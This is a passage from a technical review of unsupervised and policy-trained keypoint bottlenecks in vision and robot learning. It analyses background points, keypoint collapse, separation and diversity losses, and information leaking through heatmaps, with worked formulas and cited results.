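The system then fills in a missing keypoint's position by interpolating between the frames before and after, so a drawn dot may be an estimate, as with the Kalman filter of Finn and colleagues. The classifier also receives the keypoint's intensity and can give less weight to the point.

### How evaluations and figures hide background points

Researchers often remove most of the background before they evaluate the keypoints. For Human3.6M, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the background with a tool supplied with the data, cropped the videos to the body and roughly aligned the feet. Dundar and colleagues kept the background but cropped the images to a square around the centre of the annotated joints. Jakab and colleagues also used the annotations to crop the videos loosely around the actors. They report that all the keypoints lie on the actors and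 follow their bodies. This may well be true, since their generator could copy the still background from the source frame. However, they judged this by looking at example frames, and in a crop centred on a person, even a keypoint that never moves can lie on the body much of the time.

Learned keypoints look less reliable when the pictures are not aligned in this way. Ryou and Perona (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Keypoint Discovery*, applied the methods of Jakab and Zhang to photographs of animals facing different directions. Many keypoints stayed at similar places in the image whichever way the animal faced, so the same keypoint could mark the front legs in one photograph and the back legs in the next. To correct this, Ryou and Perona required five of the keypoints to also supply the features for recognising the kind of animal. These five consistently marked distinctive parts such as the face.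 The method needs only one label per image, but it is no longer fully unsupervised.

The fall-detection system of Haque and colleagues is aimed at real homes, but it still removes the background. A separate network, YOLOv8, cuts the person out of every frame before the system extracts keypoints. The researchers explain that furniture, clutter and changes in lighting could otherwise add noise. They do not report a run without this step, so their results cannot show how the keypoints would behave in a furnished room.

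Their most striking result came from a small test with 18 clips in which much of the body was hidden or out of view. The system detected 88.9% of the falls with learned keypoints and 46.7% with OpenPose, a standard detector of labelled body joints. The researchers suggest that learned keypoints can settle on whatever structure remains visible, while OpenPose has to look for joints that are not visible. This result depends on keeping the background out of the picture, because the learned keypoints could otherwise settle on an object such as a chair.

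Removing the background also reduces the learned keypoint detector's computational advantage over OpenPose. The learned detector uses at most 0.1 trillion operations per second, compared with 2.0 to 6.8 trillion for OpenPose, but cutting out the person adds about 5.5 trillion with either detector. Over the whole front end, the advantage falls from roughly a hundredfold to about twofold at most.

Some figures also leave out keypoints. Jakab and colleagues trained 10 keypoints on faces and show 8 of them in the figure that compares keypoints with heatmaps. For toy cars and aeroplanes, they trained 20 and show the most stable ones. They disclose this in the captions, and choosing clear examples is normal in a paper, but a reader needs to see the omitted keypoints to judge how often keypoints miss the object.

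The usual score does not fill this gap, because the linear map from keypoints to annotated landmarks can ignore a stray point. On Human3.6M, Dundar and colleagues measured errors of 3.07% and 2.86% of the image size for two versions of their baseline, and 2.73% for their improved model. You could not tell from these similar errors that the baseline had a keypoint with more than 99.9% of its response on the background. The score also depends on where the coordinates start, because the map has no constant term. When the researchers moved the origin from the centre of the picture to the top left corner, the accuracy of one baseline on the sign-language videos changed from 73.4% to 72.7%, although the keypoints stayed the same.

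Their other measure, the share of each heatmap inside the person's mask, is much more informative. It needs masks for only a sample of test images, and it gives one number per keypoint, so the keypoints can be sorted to find the worst. Counting how often the dot itself lies inside the mask, on uncropped images and for all K keypoints, is also useful, because the dot of a heatmap with two peaks can fall between them.

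## Background points in policies trained on actions

In practice, training keypoints on actions instead of image generation seems to reduce background points but not remove them. An image generator has to redraw the whole scene, including the wallpaper, so a keypoint on the wallpaper can lower its error. A policy's training error measures only how closely it reproduces the right actions, which usually don't depend on the wallpaper. Keypoints that work well in the training scenes can still fail when something new appears in the image.

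### Before and after learning the task

In an early comparison, Levine and colleagues drew the points from a finished policy and from the network used to pretrain its vision layers on the same images. The pretraining network learned to predict the target object's position from images of the robot moving the object around in its left gripper. The finished policy had more points on the target object and the robot's arm, and fewer on background objects. In a task where the robot screws a cap onto a bottle, the pretraining network had points only on the bottle's right edge, while the finished policy had points on both sides and one on the cap. The evidence is a set of example images, with no count of the points.

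The researchers also compared the full policy with one that kept the position network's keypoints and learned only the layers after them. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts in the training scenes and in scenes with distractors. To add distractors, they hung clothes on the rack, put clutter around the bottle and the hammer, and stood the cube on a table instead of holding it in the gripper.

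| Task | Keypoints trained on the task: training scenes | With distractors | Keypoints trained on position only: training scenes | With distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger | 100 | 100 | 88.9 | 83.3 |
| Shape-sorting cube | 96.3 | 87.5 | 70.4 | 40.0 |
| Toy hammer | 91.1 | 78.3 | 62.2 | 53.3 |
| Bottle cap | 88.9 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 27.5 |

Training the keypoints on the task raised the success rate in every column, but it is less clear that this made the policy better at ignoring distractors. In the bottle task, distractors lowered the two policies' success rates by about the same amount (26 and 28 percentage points). In the hammer task, they lowered the task-trained policy's success rate slightly more (13 points against 9). The two policies showed a large difference in robustness only in the cube task.

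Levine and colleagues attribute the tolerance to distractors that they did find partly to the softmax. A distractor is unlikely to activate a filter as strongly as the real object does, and the softmax suppresses the weaker response. In one example, the policy's points did not respond to a second bottle in the background that was absent during training. The policies did poorly when the backdrop changed drastically, or when a distractor touched or covered the object.

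### Points that training leaves where they are

The action error can move a keypoint only through its two coordinates. The training signal for each score in the heatmap is therefore the score's effect on the coordinates multiplied by the coordinates' effect on the action error. If the later layers give the keypoint almost no weight, the second factor is close to zero, and so is the signal for every score. The heatmap hardly changes, and the keypoint stays where its initial weights put it. If that is a mark on the table, the keypoint can remain there throughout training without harming the policy.

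A background point that the policy doesn't use mainly misleads people inspecting the policy, who may see a dot on the table and conclude that the policy relies on the table. Training on actions doesn't reward such points, as a reconstruction loss can, but it doesn't remove them either.

### When demonstrations are scarce

In *GAP*, Buoso and colleagues make the stronger claim that the network actively uses the background when it has few demonstrations. Their policies learn simulated tasks from 15 to 50 demonstrations, seen by one camera facing the scene and one on the robot's wrist. The adapter on top of the frozen image network has two convolutional layers before the spatial softmax and passes 16 keypoints per camera to a diffusion policy. The researchers report that the keypoints follow objects when there are more than 200 demonstrations, but with so few they fix on high-contrast, static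 distractors such as table textures. They attribute this to a weak training signal, because the action error provides so little information about where a keypoint should lie.

A small data set makes shortcuts easier to find. Suppose the right action depends on the object's starting position, and a hundred other details of the scene vary independently of that position across demonstrations. With 15 demonstrations, the best-matching detail would typically have a correlation of about 0.65 with the object's position by chance. With 200 demonstrations, the correlation would be about 0.2.

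This explanation does not fit every point on a table texture. If the camera is fixed, a keypoint that stays on a mark on the table has the same coordinates in every frame, and a constant cannot help predict actions that change. Some of the points that Buoso and colleagues describe may therefore not help the policy. A table point can still affect the actions if its coordinates vary, for example because the arm covers the mark or the heatmap also responds weakly to the object. In the wrist camera's images, the whole table shifts as the hand moves, so a point on it does carry information.

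The remedy in *GAP* is to train the adapter on object positions before the policy training begins. For this the researchers use a simple simulated task in which a robot arm lifts a cube from a plain white table. A script generates 100 runs, and the simulator supplies a mask of the pixels that belong to each object. The adapter learns for about 40 minutes on one graphics card, without seeing any actions. Its keypoints form separate groups for the separate things in the scene, such as the gripper and the cube. Within each group of K keypoints $p_k$, one loss term pulls their average position $\bar{p}$ towards the centre c of the object's mask, and another matches their spread to the object's size:

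$$L_{\text{center}} = \lVert \bar{p} - c \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{spread}} = \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert p_k - \bar{p}\rVert - 0.8\sqrt{A/\pi}\right)^2$$

A is the area of the mask. For a round object of radius R, the second term is zero when the keypoints' mean distance from their average position is 0.8R. A third term is a separation loss. Afterwards, the researchers discard the masks and train the adapter and the policy together on demonstrations of the actual task, using only the action error.

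Both formulas constrain averages, so they do not force every keypoint onto the object. If half of the keypoints lay 0.4R from the centre and half lay 1.2R from it, in opposite pairs, both terms would be zero even though half of the keypoints would be outside the object.

The pre-training raises success rates. On Square, a task in which the robot fits a nut over a peg, policies with the pretrained network VC-1 and an ordinary spatial softmax succeeded in 23% of attempts after 30 demonstrations. With *GAP*, they succeeded in 37%. The lead was larger after 50 demonstrations (53% against 32%) and small after 100 (68% against 64%). On StackCube, which uses a different simulator from the one used in pre-training, *GAP* succeeded in 61% of attempts after 30 demonstrations, compared with 28% for the ordinary layer. After 15 demonstrations of StackCube, training the entire image network gave a slightly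 higher rate than *GAP* (22% against 20%), but the difference was well within the variation between runs.

As a control, Buoso and colleagues also pre-trained the ordinary adapter on the cube-lifting task in the usual way, by predicting actions. The resulting policies lifted the cube every time, but transferring the adapter to Square gave 19% success, compared with 23% without any pre-training. The drop is about as large as the variation between runs, so it may not be real, but there was no gain. Training on actions can therefore produce a policy that solves an easy task perfectly with keypoints that don't help on the next one.

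### Success rates are not a count of background points

Buoso and colleagues do not measure how many keypoints lie on the table, with or without their method. Their statement about table textures is an observation without numbers, and otherwise they infer better keypoints from better success rates. The pictures of keypoints on objects show the adapter after pre-training but before any policy training, so they do not show where the points lie after the action error has adjusted them.

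The success rates are consistent with this explanation, but they also fit others. *GAP* also spreads the keypoints over the object and keeps them apart, and removing any one of its three loss terms lowered success on Square. Its lead shrank after 100 demonstrations, as expected if more data moved the ordinary keypoints onto objects, but two methods that both improve with data could also converge for other reasons.

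The table used in pre-training may matter. The researchers repeated the StackCube experiment with pre-training on the task's wooden table, on a white table in the same simulator, and in the other simulator. After 30 demonstrations, the success rates were similar (56%, 54% and 61%, in that order). After 15, they were 36%, 28% and 19%. With very little data, it may help if the adapter has already learned to keep its keypoints off that particular table. But results varied widely between runs, and the robot and lighting may also look different in the other simulator.

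The simulator provides masks for the test scenes too, so it would be easy to measure the share of each heatmap that falls inside the object's mask. Dundar and colleagues used this measure for images of people. Here it would show whether the keypoints moved from the table to the object as the number of demonstrations grew.

### When the scene changes

Changing the background tests more directly whether a policy depends on it. Three comparisons of spatial softmax with other layers used this test, and their results seem at first to disagree.

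The most favourable remark about spatial softmax is in an appendix to *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *The Temporal Trap*. They found that spatial softmax performed best on average across ten simulated tasks with features from VC-1. The average probably refers to unchanged scenes, since their own method, attentive pooling, led by about 20% when they altered the lighting or the table's texture. Attentive pooling learns a query vector, scores every image patch against it, and passes on a weighted sum of the patches' features.

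The group's later paper, *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, extends the comparison to 14 pretrained networks with 25 demonstrations per task. In unchanged scenes, Tsagkas and colleagues found spatial softmax slightly ahead of attentive pooling (66.4%) and the networks' ordinary summary features (63.1%). With new lighting or a new table texture, it did worse than even the summary features for 11 of the 14 networks. In both papers, spatial softmax works well in the training scene and poorly outside it.

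These experiments tested only keypoints computed from frozen image networks, not learned keypoints in general. Spatial softmax has no weights, so training the policy could not move the keypoints. The layer turned each feature channel into a point, 768 for a network like VC-1, and the policy could learn only how much weight to give each one. The poor results show that 25 demonstrations did not teach the policy to ignore the points that a new table would disturb.

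Zhuang, Kyrki and Kragic (2024), in *Raising Body Ownership in End-to-End Visuomotor Policy Learning via Robot-Centric Pooling*, tested a spatial softmax whose image network was trained together with the policy. The policy learned from 3,000 simulated runs in which a robot arm reached for a tin can among other small objects. The researchers then added a large distractor in one of four positions. The distractor was a second robot of the same type, a robot of another type, or a potted plant, and both extra robots moved at random. The table compares the success rates (in %) of spatial softmax and the researchers' own layer, robot-centric pooling, averaged over three trained networks. Without a distractor, spatial softmax succeeded in 86% of attempts and robot-centric pooling in 90%.

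| Distractor | Layer | Behind, left | Behind, right | Beside | In front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of robot | Spatial softmax | 57.3 | 50.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| | Robot-centric pooling | 62.7 | 86.7 | 81.3 | 74.0 |
| Other type of robot | Spatial softmax | 62.7 | 17.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Robot-centric pooling | 56.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 | 67.3 |
| Potted plant | Spatial softmax | 78.0 | 84.7 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
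| | Robot-centric pooling | 82.0 | 85.3 | 82.0 | 81.3 |

On a real robot, moving a screen to reveal a second robot reduced the success rate from 90% to 14% with spatial softmax and from 96% to 92% with robot-centric pooling.

The 3,000 runs are many more than the 200 demonstrations after which Buoso and colleagues saw keypoints settle on objects. Evidently, a policy trained on plenty of data from one kind of scene can still fail when a distractor absent from that data appears. A keypoint may well have been on the robot throughout training. If a second, identical robot appears, a filter that responds to the gripper has two equal peaks. The softmax suppresses neither, so the keypoint falls between the robots. This mechanism explains the effect of the plant less easily. The researchers did not plot the keypoints, but their maps of the pixels that most influenced the policy covered both the robot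 and the distractor.

Robot-centric pooling compares every image region with the robot's joint angles and hand position, and passes on the features of the best match. Part of its advantage over the spatial softmax baseline may come from its training data. It learned the matching from images in which the researchers had pasted the robot onto random backgrounds, often with a second robot, and the baseline was not trained on such images.

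### Selecting the region in other ways

Robot-centric pooling is robust, but it can perform worse than spatial softmax when no distractors are added. *Localized Visual Feature Aggregation via Focus Pooling for Visuomotor Policies* compares several layers on six simulated manipulation tasks under this condition, with 100 demonstrations each. Robot-centric pooling averaged a 17.8% success rate, about half that of spatial softmax (35.7%). These tasks depend on details of the objects, which the layer may discard because it keeps only the region matching the robot's own state.

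FocusPool, the method the paper introduces, averaged 52.7%. It forms a query from the robot's state, refines it with information from the image, and weights image regions by how well they match the query. It uses finer-grid features from an earlier stage of the image network. Spatial softmax did worse on these features than on the final ones, and its keypoints looked noisy in the example images. On a real robot, FocusPool succeeded in 80% of 60 attempts and spatial softmax in about 52%.

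Like *GAP*, FocusPool needs early guidance on where to focus. At the start of training, a weak extra loss directs its weights to the place where the robot's hand will go next, then fades to zero within 5,000 steps. Without this loss, average success was 46.2%. The researchers explain that a randomly initialised query may settle on an arbitrary place that still helps to predict the action, and training then reinforces this focus.

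A keypoint in an arbitrary place can be predictive because each cell in a deep network combines information from a wide area. The images in this study are 76 pixels wide, but a cell in the final feature map of ResNet-18 can in principle respond to an area 435 pixels wide. Cells usually respond most to what is near them, but a keypoint on the table could still mark a response to the object beside it, so its position alone does not establish that the policy uses the table.

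Some researchers avoid the problem by taking keypoints from an outside model, for example by matching an object's parts to a reference image using pretrained features. The action error then doesn't affect where the points lie. Buoso and colleagues object that such methods add computation while the robot is running or make the robot dependent on the reference image. The keypoints' relevance also depends on how well a person or model chose them.

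### A useful anchor or a shortcut

So far, a keypoint on the background has counted as a fault. But a policy sometimes needs one. Suppose the camera has moved slightly, so that everything in the image shifts sideways by an unknown distance d. An object that used to appear at position $X_o$ now appears at $x_o = X_o + d$, and the edge of the table appears at $x_e = X_e + d$. The policy cannot tell from $x_o$ alone whether the object or the camera has moved. The difference between the two positions solves the problem:

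$$x_o - x_e = X_o - X_e$$

A keypoint on the table edge is a useful anchor only if the camera moves or its position differs between demonstrations. The keypoint then lets the policy locate the object relative to the table. If the camera tilted or moved closer, the policy would need more than one anchor.

The image-shift test by Zhuang and colleagues suggests that policies learn to use references of this kind. During training, the researchers shifted the images at random by up to 7% of their width. In tests, the policy with spatial softmax worked with shifts in about this range and failed with larger ones. A 5% shift is about 11 pixels, or roughly 12 cm on the table, and the robot had to come within a few centimetres of its target. So the policy must have located the can relative to something that shifted with it. This could have been the robot's own arm or part of the scenery; the test does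 not distinguish between them. The failure at larger shifts also shows that the policy had not learned a general rule based on differences between positions.

A shortcut is a point whose position only happened to correlate with the object's position in the training data. Levine and colleagues covered the robot's left arm with cloth because its gripper held the target object, so the network could have learned to infer the object's position from the arm's. The cloth may not have fully prevented this. When they placed the cube on a table instead, success with the position network's keypoints fell from 70.4% to 40%. Some of those points may have followed the gripper, but other changes in the scene could also explain the fall.

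Replacing the table's texture does not separate anchors from shortcuts. A policy that used the table as a reference and one that used it as a shortcut could both fail, so the results of Tsagkas and colleagues show dependence on the scene without showing whether it was reasonable. Moving things separately is more informative:

- If the camera moves and the scene stays the same, a policy with a working anchor still reaches the object. A policy that relies on a shortcut in place of the object reaches for the wrong spot, unless it also has an anchor.
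- If only the object moves, the anchor stays where it is and the robot follows the object. With a shortcut, the robot goes to where the object would have been according to the background point.

The policy's sensitivity to each coordinate gives a further check. Let $\hat{x}_k$ be the horizontal position of keypoint k. If an action a must not change when all K keypoints shift sideways together, then

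$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial a}{\partial \hat{x}_k} = 0$$

When one keypoint is on the object and another is on the table edge, the policy subtracts one position from the other, so its sensitivities to them are equal in size and opposite in sign. A shortcut point replaces the object's position, so if it moved in the same direction as the object during training, its sensitivity has the same sign as the object's would have had. An idle point has a sensitivity near zero. Three neighboring keypoints on the same table edge can therefore be a reference point, a shortcut and an idle point.

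## Several keypoints on one spot

The third assumption is that different dots mark different things, which soft-argmax does not ensure. Collapse, in which several keypoints settle on the same position, takes three forms:

- All the keypoints sit near the centre of the image and stay there when the object moves.
- Two or more keypoints follow the same part of an object, such as the tip of the nose.
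- The keypoints follow the object in a cluster so tight that it covers only a small part of it.

Buoso and colleagues use "bottleneck collapse" more broadly, to mean that keypoints are no longer grounded on the object, including when they are well separated but lie on the table.

### Stuck at the centre

All keypoints start near the centre because the heatmaps of an untrained network are almost flat. The keypoints normally move away from the centre as the heatmaps develop peaks. Zhang and colleagues showed how this movement can fail by following the heatmaps of a face model with 10 keypoints through training. The heatmaps start with random values over the whole image, and the values gradually gather in one place. If no loss term keeps the keypoints apart, every heatmap can end up with its peak at the centre, and gradient descent may not escape this state.

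The other loss terms probably contribute. While a dot is at the centre, the concentration penalty favours low scores near the edges of the image, which leaves a peak in the middle. The reconstruction loss should work against this, since ten blobs in one place give the image generator little information about a face. But Zhang and colleagues keep the weight of this loss low at first, because strong signals from an untrained generator would disrupt training. On faces, they raise the weight tenfold after 100,000 training steps and again after 200,000, but the heatmaps may have settled long before then.

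Keypoints can also spread out without a special penalty. Jakab and colleagues trained with only a reconstruction loss, and their 10 keypoints predicted the facial landmarks about as well as those of Zhang and colleagues.

Sun and colleagues found that rotation can also draw keypoints to the centre. Their videos show mice from above, facing in any direction, so they rotate each image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and penalise keypoints that fail to rotate with it. With this equivariance loss, the keypoints tended to converge on the image centre, the only position that these rotations leave unchanged. A keypoint that ignores the image and stays at a fixed distance and direction from the centre has an error of $\sqrt{2}\,r$ for a quarter turn and $2r$ for a half turn, where r is the distance, so the error vanishes only when r is zero. Under the random warps of Zhang and colleagues, a fixed keypoint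 at the centre would still have an error, because those warps also shift the image by up to 15% of its size.

Sun and colleagues add the rotation loss only after the keypoints have settled on body parts, and they add a separation loss at the same time.

### Copies of one landmark

An equivariance loss also permits duplicate keypoints. In *Unsupervised learning of object landmarks by factorized spatial embeddings*, Thewlis, Bilen and Vedaldi (2017) trained keypoints on warped photographs without reconstructing any image. If one keypoint follows the corner of the mouth perfectly through every warp, its loss is zero, and the loss is still zero if all K keypoints follow that corner. Thewlis and colleagues point out that the loss ensures the network learns at least one good landmark but does not prevent it from learning K identical copies.

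Training on actions has the same problem. A second keypoint on the gripper's fingertip gives the policy almost no new information, but minimizing the action error does little to move it.

Duplicates may even help slightly. Thewlis and colleagues locate keypoints with a resolution of only two pixels, and suggest this is one reason why using more keypoints improved their results. If four keypoints mark the same spot with independent errors, averaging them halves the error. However, keypoints with nearly identical heatmaps make nearly identical errors, so averaging them would help much less.

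### Clusters that are too tight

A tight cluster of keypoints can locate an object well but still give a poor estimate of its orientation. Suppose two keypoints are s pixels apart on an object, and each has an independent error of e pixels in every direction. The direction of the line between them then has an error of about $\sqrt{2}\,e/s$ radians. If e is one pixel, the error in the object's angle is about 2 degrees for keypoints 40 pixels apart and about 20 degrees for keypoints 4 pixels apart. An error of 20 degrees could be too much for a robot that has to fit a nut over a peg.

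A loss that rewards closeness to the object's centre can produce such a cluster. The centring term used by Buoso and colleagues would allow one, so they combine it with one that rewards spread.

### Penalising small distances

Zhang and colleagues prevent collapse with a separation loss, and Sun and colleagues use the same formula:

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \sum_{k \neq k'} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert (x_{k'}, y_{k'}) - (x_k, y_k)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_{\text{sep}}^2}\right)$$

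The sum includes every pair of keypoints twice, once in each order. The constant $\sigma_{\text{sep}}$ controls how quickly the penalty fades with distance. For 10 keypoints on faces, Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.06, or 6% of the image width.

If two keypoints are 0.03 apart, the exponent is −0.0009/0.0072, or −0.125, so each ordering of the pair contributes 0.88 and the loss is about 1.77. At a distance of 0.18, the exponent is −4.5, each ordering contributes 0.011, and the loss is about 0.02. The penalty therefore acts only on close neighbours and does not spread the keypoints evenly over the image.

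It is also weak at very short range. The push between two keypoints at distance d is proportional to

$$\frac{d}{\sigma_{\text{sep}}^2}\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma_{\text{sep}}^2}\right)$$

which is largest when d equals $\sigma_{\text{sep}}$ and falls to zero when d is zero. At a tenth of $\sigma_{\text{sep}}$, the push is only about a sixth of its maximum. Random initial weights make an exact coincidence unlikely, but the penalty works better at stopping keypoints from merging than at separating keypoints that have already merged.

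Zhang and colleagues tested each loss term by leaving it out. With all the terms, the error on the MAFL faces was 3.15% of the distance between the eyes. It rose most, to 16.56%, without the separation loss. It was 8.42% without the equivariance loss, 3.91% without the concentration penalty and 3.45% without the reconstruction loss. The softmax across heatmaps in their layer evidently did not stop keypoints from landing on the same spot, although it should encourage each heatmap to detect a different pattern. Ten heatmaps can share the central pixels equally and all have their average position there.

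These figures are inconsistent. The caption gives the number of keypoints as 10, but elsewhere the paper reports 3.46% for 10 keypoints and 3.15% for 30. If the reduced models had 10 keypoints, the right baseline is 3.46%, and leaving out the reconstruction loss made no difference. The separation loss has such a large effect that the conclusion about it is the same with either baseline.

The result applies to this combination of losses. A model trained mainly to reconstruct images may not need the penalty, as the work of Jakab and colleagues shows.

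### Penalising overlap

Thewlis and colleagues compare heatmaps instead of dots. Their diversity loss is

$$L_{\text{div}} = K - \sum_u \max_{k}\, p_k(u)$$

where $p_k(u)$ is the probability that heatmap k gives to cell u. If two heatmaps have all their probability in the same cell, the sum is 1 and the loss is 2 − 1 = 1. If they have it in different cells, the sum is 2 and the loss is zero. Two neighbouring cells already count as different, so Thewlis and colleagues first add up the probabilities within square blocks of cells. This moves the keypoints farther apart, although two keypoints on either side of a block's edge still escape the penalty.

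Comparing heatmaps helps when two keypoints coincide but their heatmaps differ, as happens early in training. The separation loss doesn't push the keypoints apart in this case, but the diversity loss can still act where the heatmaps overlap. However, the diversity loss can also miss coinciding keypoints. If one heatmap has peaks to the left and right of a point and another has peaks above and below it, the heatmaps don't overlap and the loss is zero, even though both keypoints lie on that point. Thewlis and colleagues reduce this risk by using a form of equivariance loss that also favours concentrated heatmaps.

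Two keypoints can correctly fall on the same spot in an image. In a photograph of a car taken from the side, the near and far front wheels can cover the same pixels. In 2018, Suwajanakorn and colleagues published a method that estimates each keypoint's depth and penalises two keypoints only if they are closer than a set margin in three dimensions. Keypoints on the two wheels can then share a pixel without a penalty.

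### Success rates do not follow collapse neatly

Buoso and colleagues also use a margin, but only for each keypoint's nearest neighbour in the image:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\max\big(0,\ \delta - \min_{j \neq k}\lVert p_k - p_j\rVert\big)\Big]^2$$

The margin δ is 0.15 in normalised image coordinates. The table gives success rates on the Square task with 30 demonstrations for every combination of the three pre-training loss terms and for a policy without pre-training.

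| Centring | Spread | Separation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.37 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.32 |
| yes | no | no | 0.30 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.26 |
| no | yes | no | 0.26 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.24 |
| no | no | yes | 0.22 |
| no | no | no | 0.23 |

Centring alone had the third-highest success rate, even though it allows all the keypoints in a group to sit on one spot, which suggests that collapse did not determine success. Adding the separation loss to centring alone lowered the rate from 0.30 to 0.24, but adding it to centring and spread together raised the rate from 0.32 to 0.37. A few keypoints in the right place may therefore be more useful to a policy than many that are merely separated.

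Buoso and colleagues write that without the separation loss, all the keypoints collapse onto the centre of the mask. This is hard to reconcile with the spread term, which was still active in that run and penalises this arrangement. Two or three clusters on opposite sides of the object would satisfy both remaining terms. The paper does not report how many keypoints coincided in any of the runs.

The gap between 0.37 and 0.32 could be chance. The ablation has no error bars, but in a separate table the full method's success rate on this task has a standard deviation of 0.06 over three runs. Policy training also later moves the keypoints again, so the success rates do not depend only on the three loss terms.

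### One heatmap for all the keypoints

*TUSK* (Jin, Sun and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need for the penalty with a different design, which uses a single heatmap for all K keypoints. The network picks the K highest peaks and suppresses weaker responses close to each one, so it cannot choose the same peak twice. It then applies soft-argmax only to a small window around each peak, which also removes the pull towards the image centre.

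Jin and colleagues say that this prevents collapse by design. Their argument holds for the choice of peaks, but they do not measure how far apart the final dots are. The windows are 11 to 27 pixels wide, depending on the data set. If two windows overlap, the averaging could draw neighbouring dots closer together.

The method works well when an image contains separate objects. On pictures of nine handwritten digits, some of which could be the same, it located 99.9% of the digits. It can also leave keypoints unused. In an example with four objects and six keypoints, four keypoints scored high and two scored low, so an inspector could hide the low-scoring ones.

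With one heatmap, the keypoints no longer have fixed identities. The network gives each keypoint a list of feature values and assigns it to the most similar of several learned types. Here the types can collapse instead of the positions. When Jin and colleagues replaced the loss that matches the types to the data with an ordinary clustering loss, the share of digits assigned the correct type fell from 92.8% to 21.1%, although the network still located 99.5% of them.

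The missing identities could be a problem for a robot's policy, since Chen and colleagues found that shuffling the order of the keypoints greatly reduced success. Jin and colleagues predict body joints from keypoints sorted by type and then from left to right, so two keypoints of the same type swap places in the list when one passes the other.

Accuracy is also lower. On Human3.6M, the error was 6.88% of the image size, compared with 4.91% for the method of Zhang and colleagues without optical flow and 2.79% for that of Lorenz and colleagues. Those two methods assume that each image contains only one person, which makes the task easier.

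### Distinct positions without new information

A separation loss can keep keypoints apart without making them encode different information. Suppose one keypoint follows a cup and a second always lies 20 pixels to its right. A convolutional network can easily produce this shift. The separation loss is close to zero and the picture shows two separate dots, but if the cup never turns or changes size, the second keypoint adds no information.

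An equivariance loss with rotations makes this trick harder, because the offset would have to turn with the cup. Sun and colleagues' network tracked 8 of 10 keypoints consistently on two mice with the rotation loss, but only 5 without it. Two of the keypoints on the white mouse's body changed order as the mouse moved, so they were distinct in each frame but did not mark the same parts throughout.

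A keypoint can also be distinct and stable but irrelevant to the evaluation. In a face model by Thewlis and colleagues, one keypoint lay on the forehead and had almost no weight in the linear map to the annotated landmarks.

The penalty could also push surplus keypoints onto the scenery, particularly if the object is small. Consider eight keypoints in a ring around the centre of a round object with a radius of 0.05, under the loss of Buoso and colleagues. Their weights are 0.5 for spread and 2.0 for separation, and the centring term is zero for a ring. If the ring has radius ρ, neighbouring keypoints are 0.765ρ apart, so the loss is

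$$0.5\,(\rho - 0.04)^2 + 2.0\,(0.15 - 0.765\rho)^2$$

as long as the neighbours are closer than the margin. It is smallest at a radius of about 0.149, roughly three times the radius of the object, so all eight keypoints would lie on the background. A real network may not be able to form such a ring, and other arrangements have other optima, but the example shows that the margin has to suit the size of the object and the number of keypoints. Zhang and colleagues make such an adjustment when they go from 10 to 30 keypoints on faces, lowering $\sigma_{\text{sep}}$ from 0.06 to 0.04.

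None of these experiments gives direct evidence of this side effect. With the separation loss switched on, Sun and colleagues found 2 background points among 6 keypoints, 2 among 10 and 9 among 20. The jump at 20 is consistent with the penalty pushing surplus keypoints off the mice, but they might have settled on the background anyway. Telling these explanations apart would require training the same model with and without the separation loss and counting the background points. Sun and colleagues compare the full loss with reconstruction alone, which removes the rotation and separation losses together, and report only how well the keypoints help to classify behaviour. Zhang and colleagues report landmark errors for their test, and Buoso and colleagues report success rates.

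### What duplicates do to an inspection

Duplicates make the number of keypoints a poor guide to how much the network encodes. If 5 of 32 keypoints follow the same fingertip, the bottleneck marks at most 28 different places. The picture may hide the duplicates, because the dot drawn last covers the others. A reader could conclude from the visible dots that some keypoints are missing, or from the model's configuration that the network tracks 32 things.

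Duplicates also distort tests that remove one keypoint at a time. Suppose that keypoints 1 and 2 both give the fingertip's horizontal position x, and that an action depends on them linearly:

$$a = w_1 \hat{x}_1 + w_2 \hat{x}_2 = (w_1 + w_2)\,x$$

The action depends only on the sum of the weights. If the inspector removes either keypoint and retrains the policy, the other can take over its weight and the performance stays the same. The inspector would conclude that the policy needs neither keypoint, although it might fail completely if both were removed.

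Without retraining, the result depends on how the weight is divided among the copies. Freezing one of five copies with equal weights removes only a fifth of the policy's response to the fingertip. If all the weight is on one copy, freezing any of the others has no effect. The weights can also be large and opposite in sign, such as 10 and −9, and then freezing either copy disrupts the policy far out of proportion to the fingertip's real importance. This follows from the formula, but none of the experiments above tested it on a trained policy.

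An inspector can look for duplicates before such a test by measuring the distance between each pair of keypoints over many frames, since two keypoints on different objects can overlap in a single frame. A pair that stays within a pixel or two while the object moves and turns is probably a duplicate, and the inspector should remove both together. This check does not find keypoints with a constant offset, like the two on the cup. To find those, the inspector can try to predict each keypoint's position from the others. A keypoint whose position can be predicted almost perfectly adds little information, even if its dot is far from the others.

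## Appearance hidden in the shape and strength of heatmaps

The fourth assumption is that only position gets through the bottleneck. An ordinary spatial softmax in a robot's policy doesn't pass on the heatmap's shape or strength, because the policy receives only the coordinates. Some other designs add a number for the heatmap's strength, draw blobs of varying width, or attach a list of features to each keypoint. This extra information doesn't appear when the keypoints are plotted as dots.

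### Why training rewards a leak

For a network trained to rebuild images, the best code is the image itself, which is why the method of Jakab and colleagues needs a bottleneck at all. Their generator can copy the appearance from the source image, but this only weakens the incentive to leak. Let v be the value of one pixel in the target, z everything the generator already has (the source image and the coordinates), and m one extra number from the target. Without m, the lowest possible average squared error for the pixel is the variance of v given z. With m, it is

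$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(v \mid z, m) \mid z\big] = \mathrm{Var}(v \mid z) - \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[v \mid z, m] \mid z\big)$$

The last term is never negative, so the extra number cannot raise the lowest possible error, and it reduces that error whenever it improves the best guess. Suppose a lamp flickers, so that a pixel is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, and the lamp's state can't be determined from the source image or the coordinates. The best guess is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.09. One bit giving the lamp's state reduces the error to zero for this pixel and every other pixel the lamp lights. Training therefore favours any route by which that bit can reach the generator.

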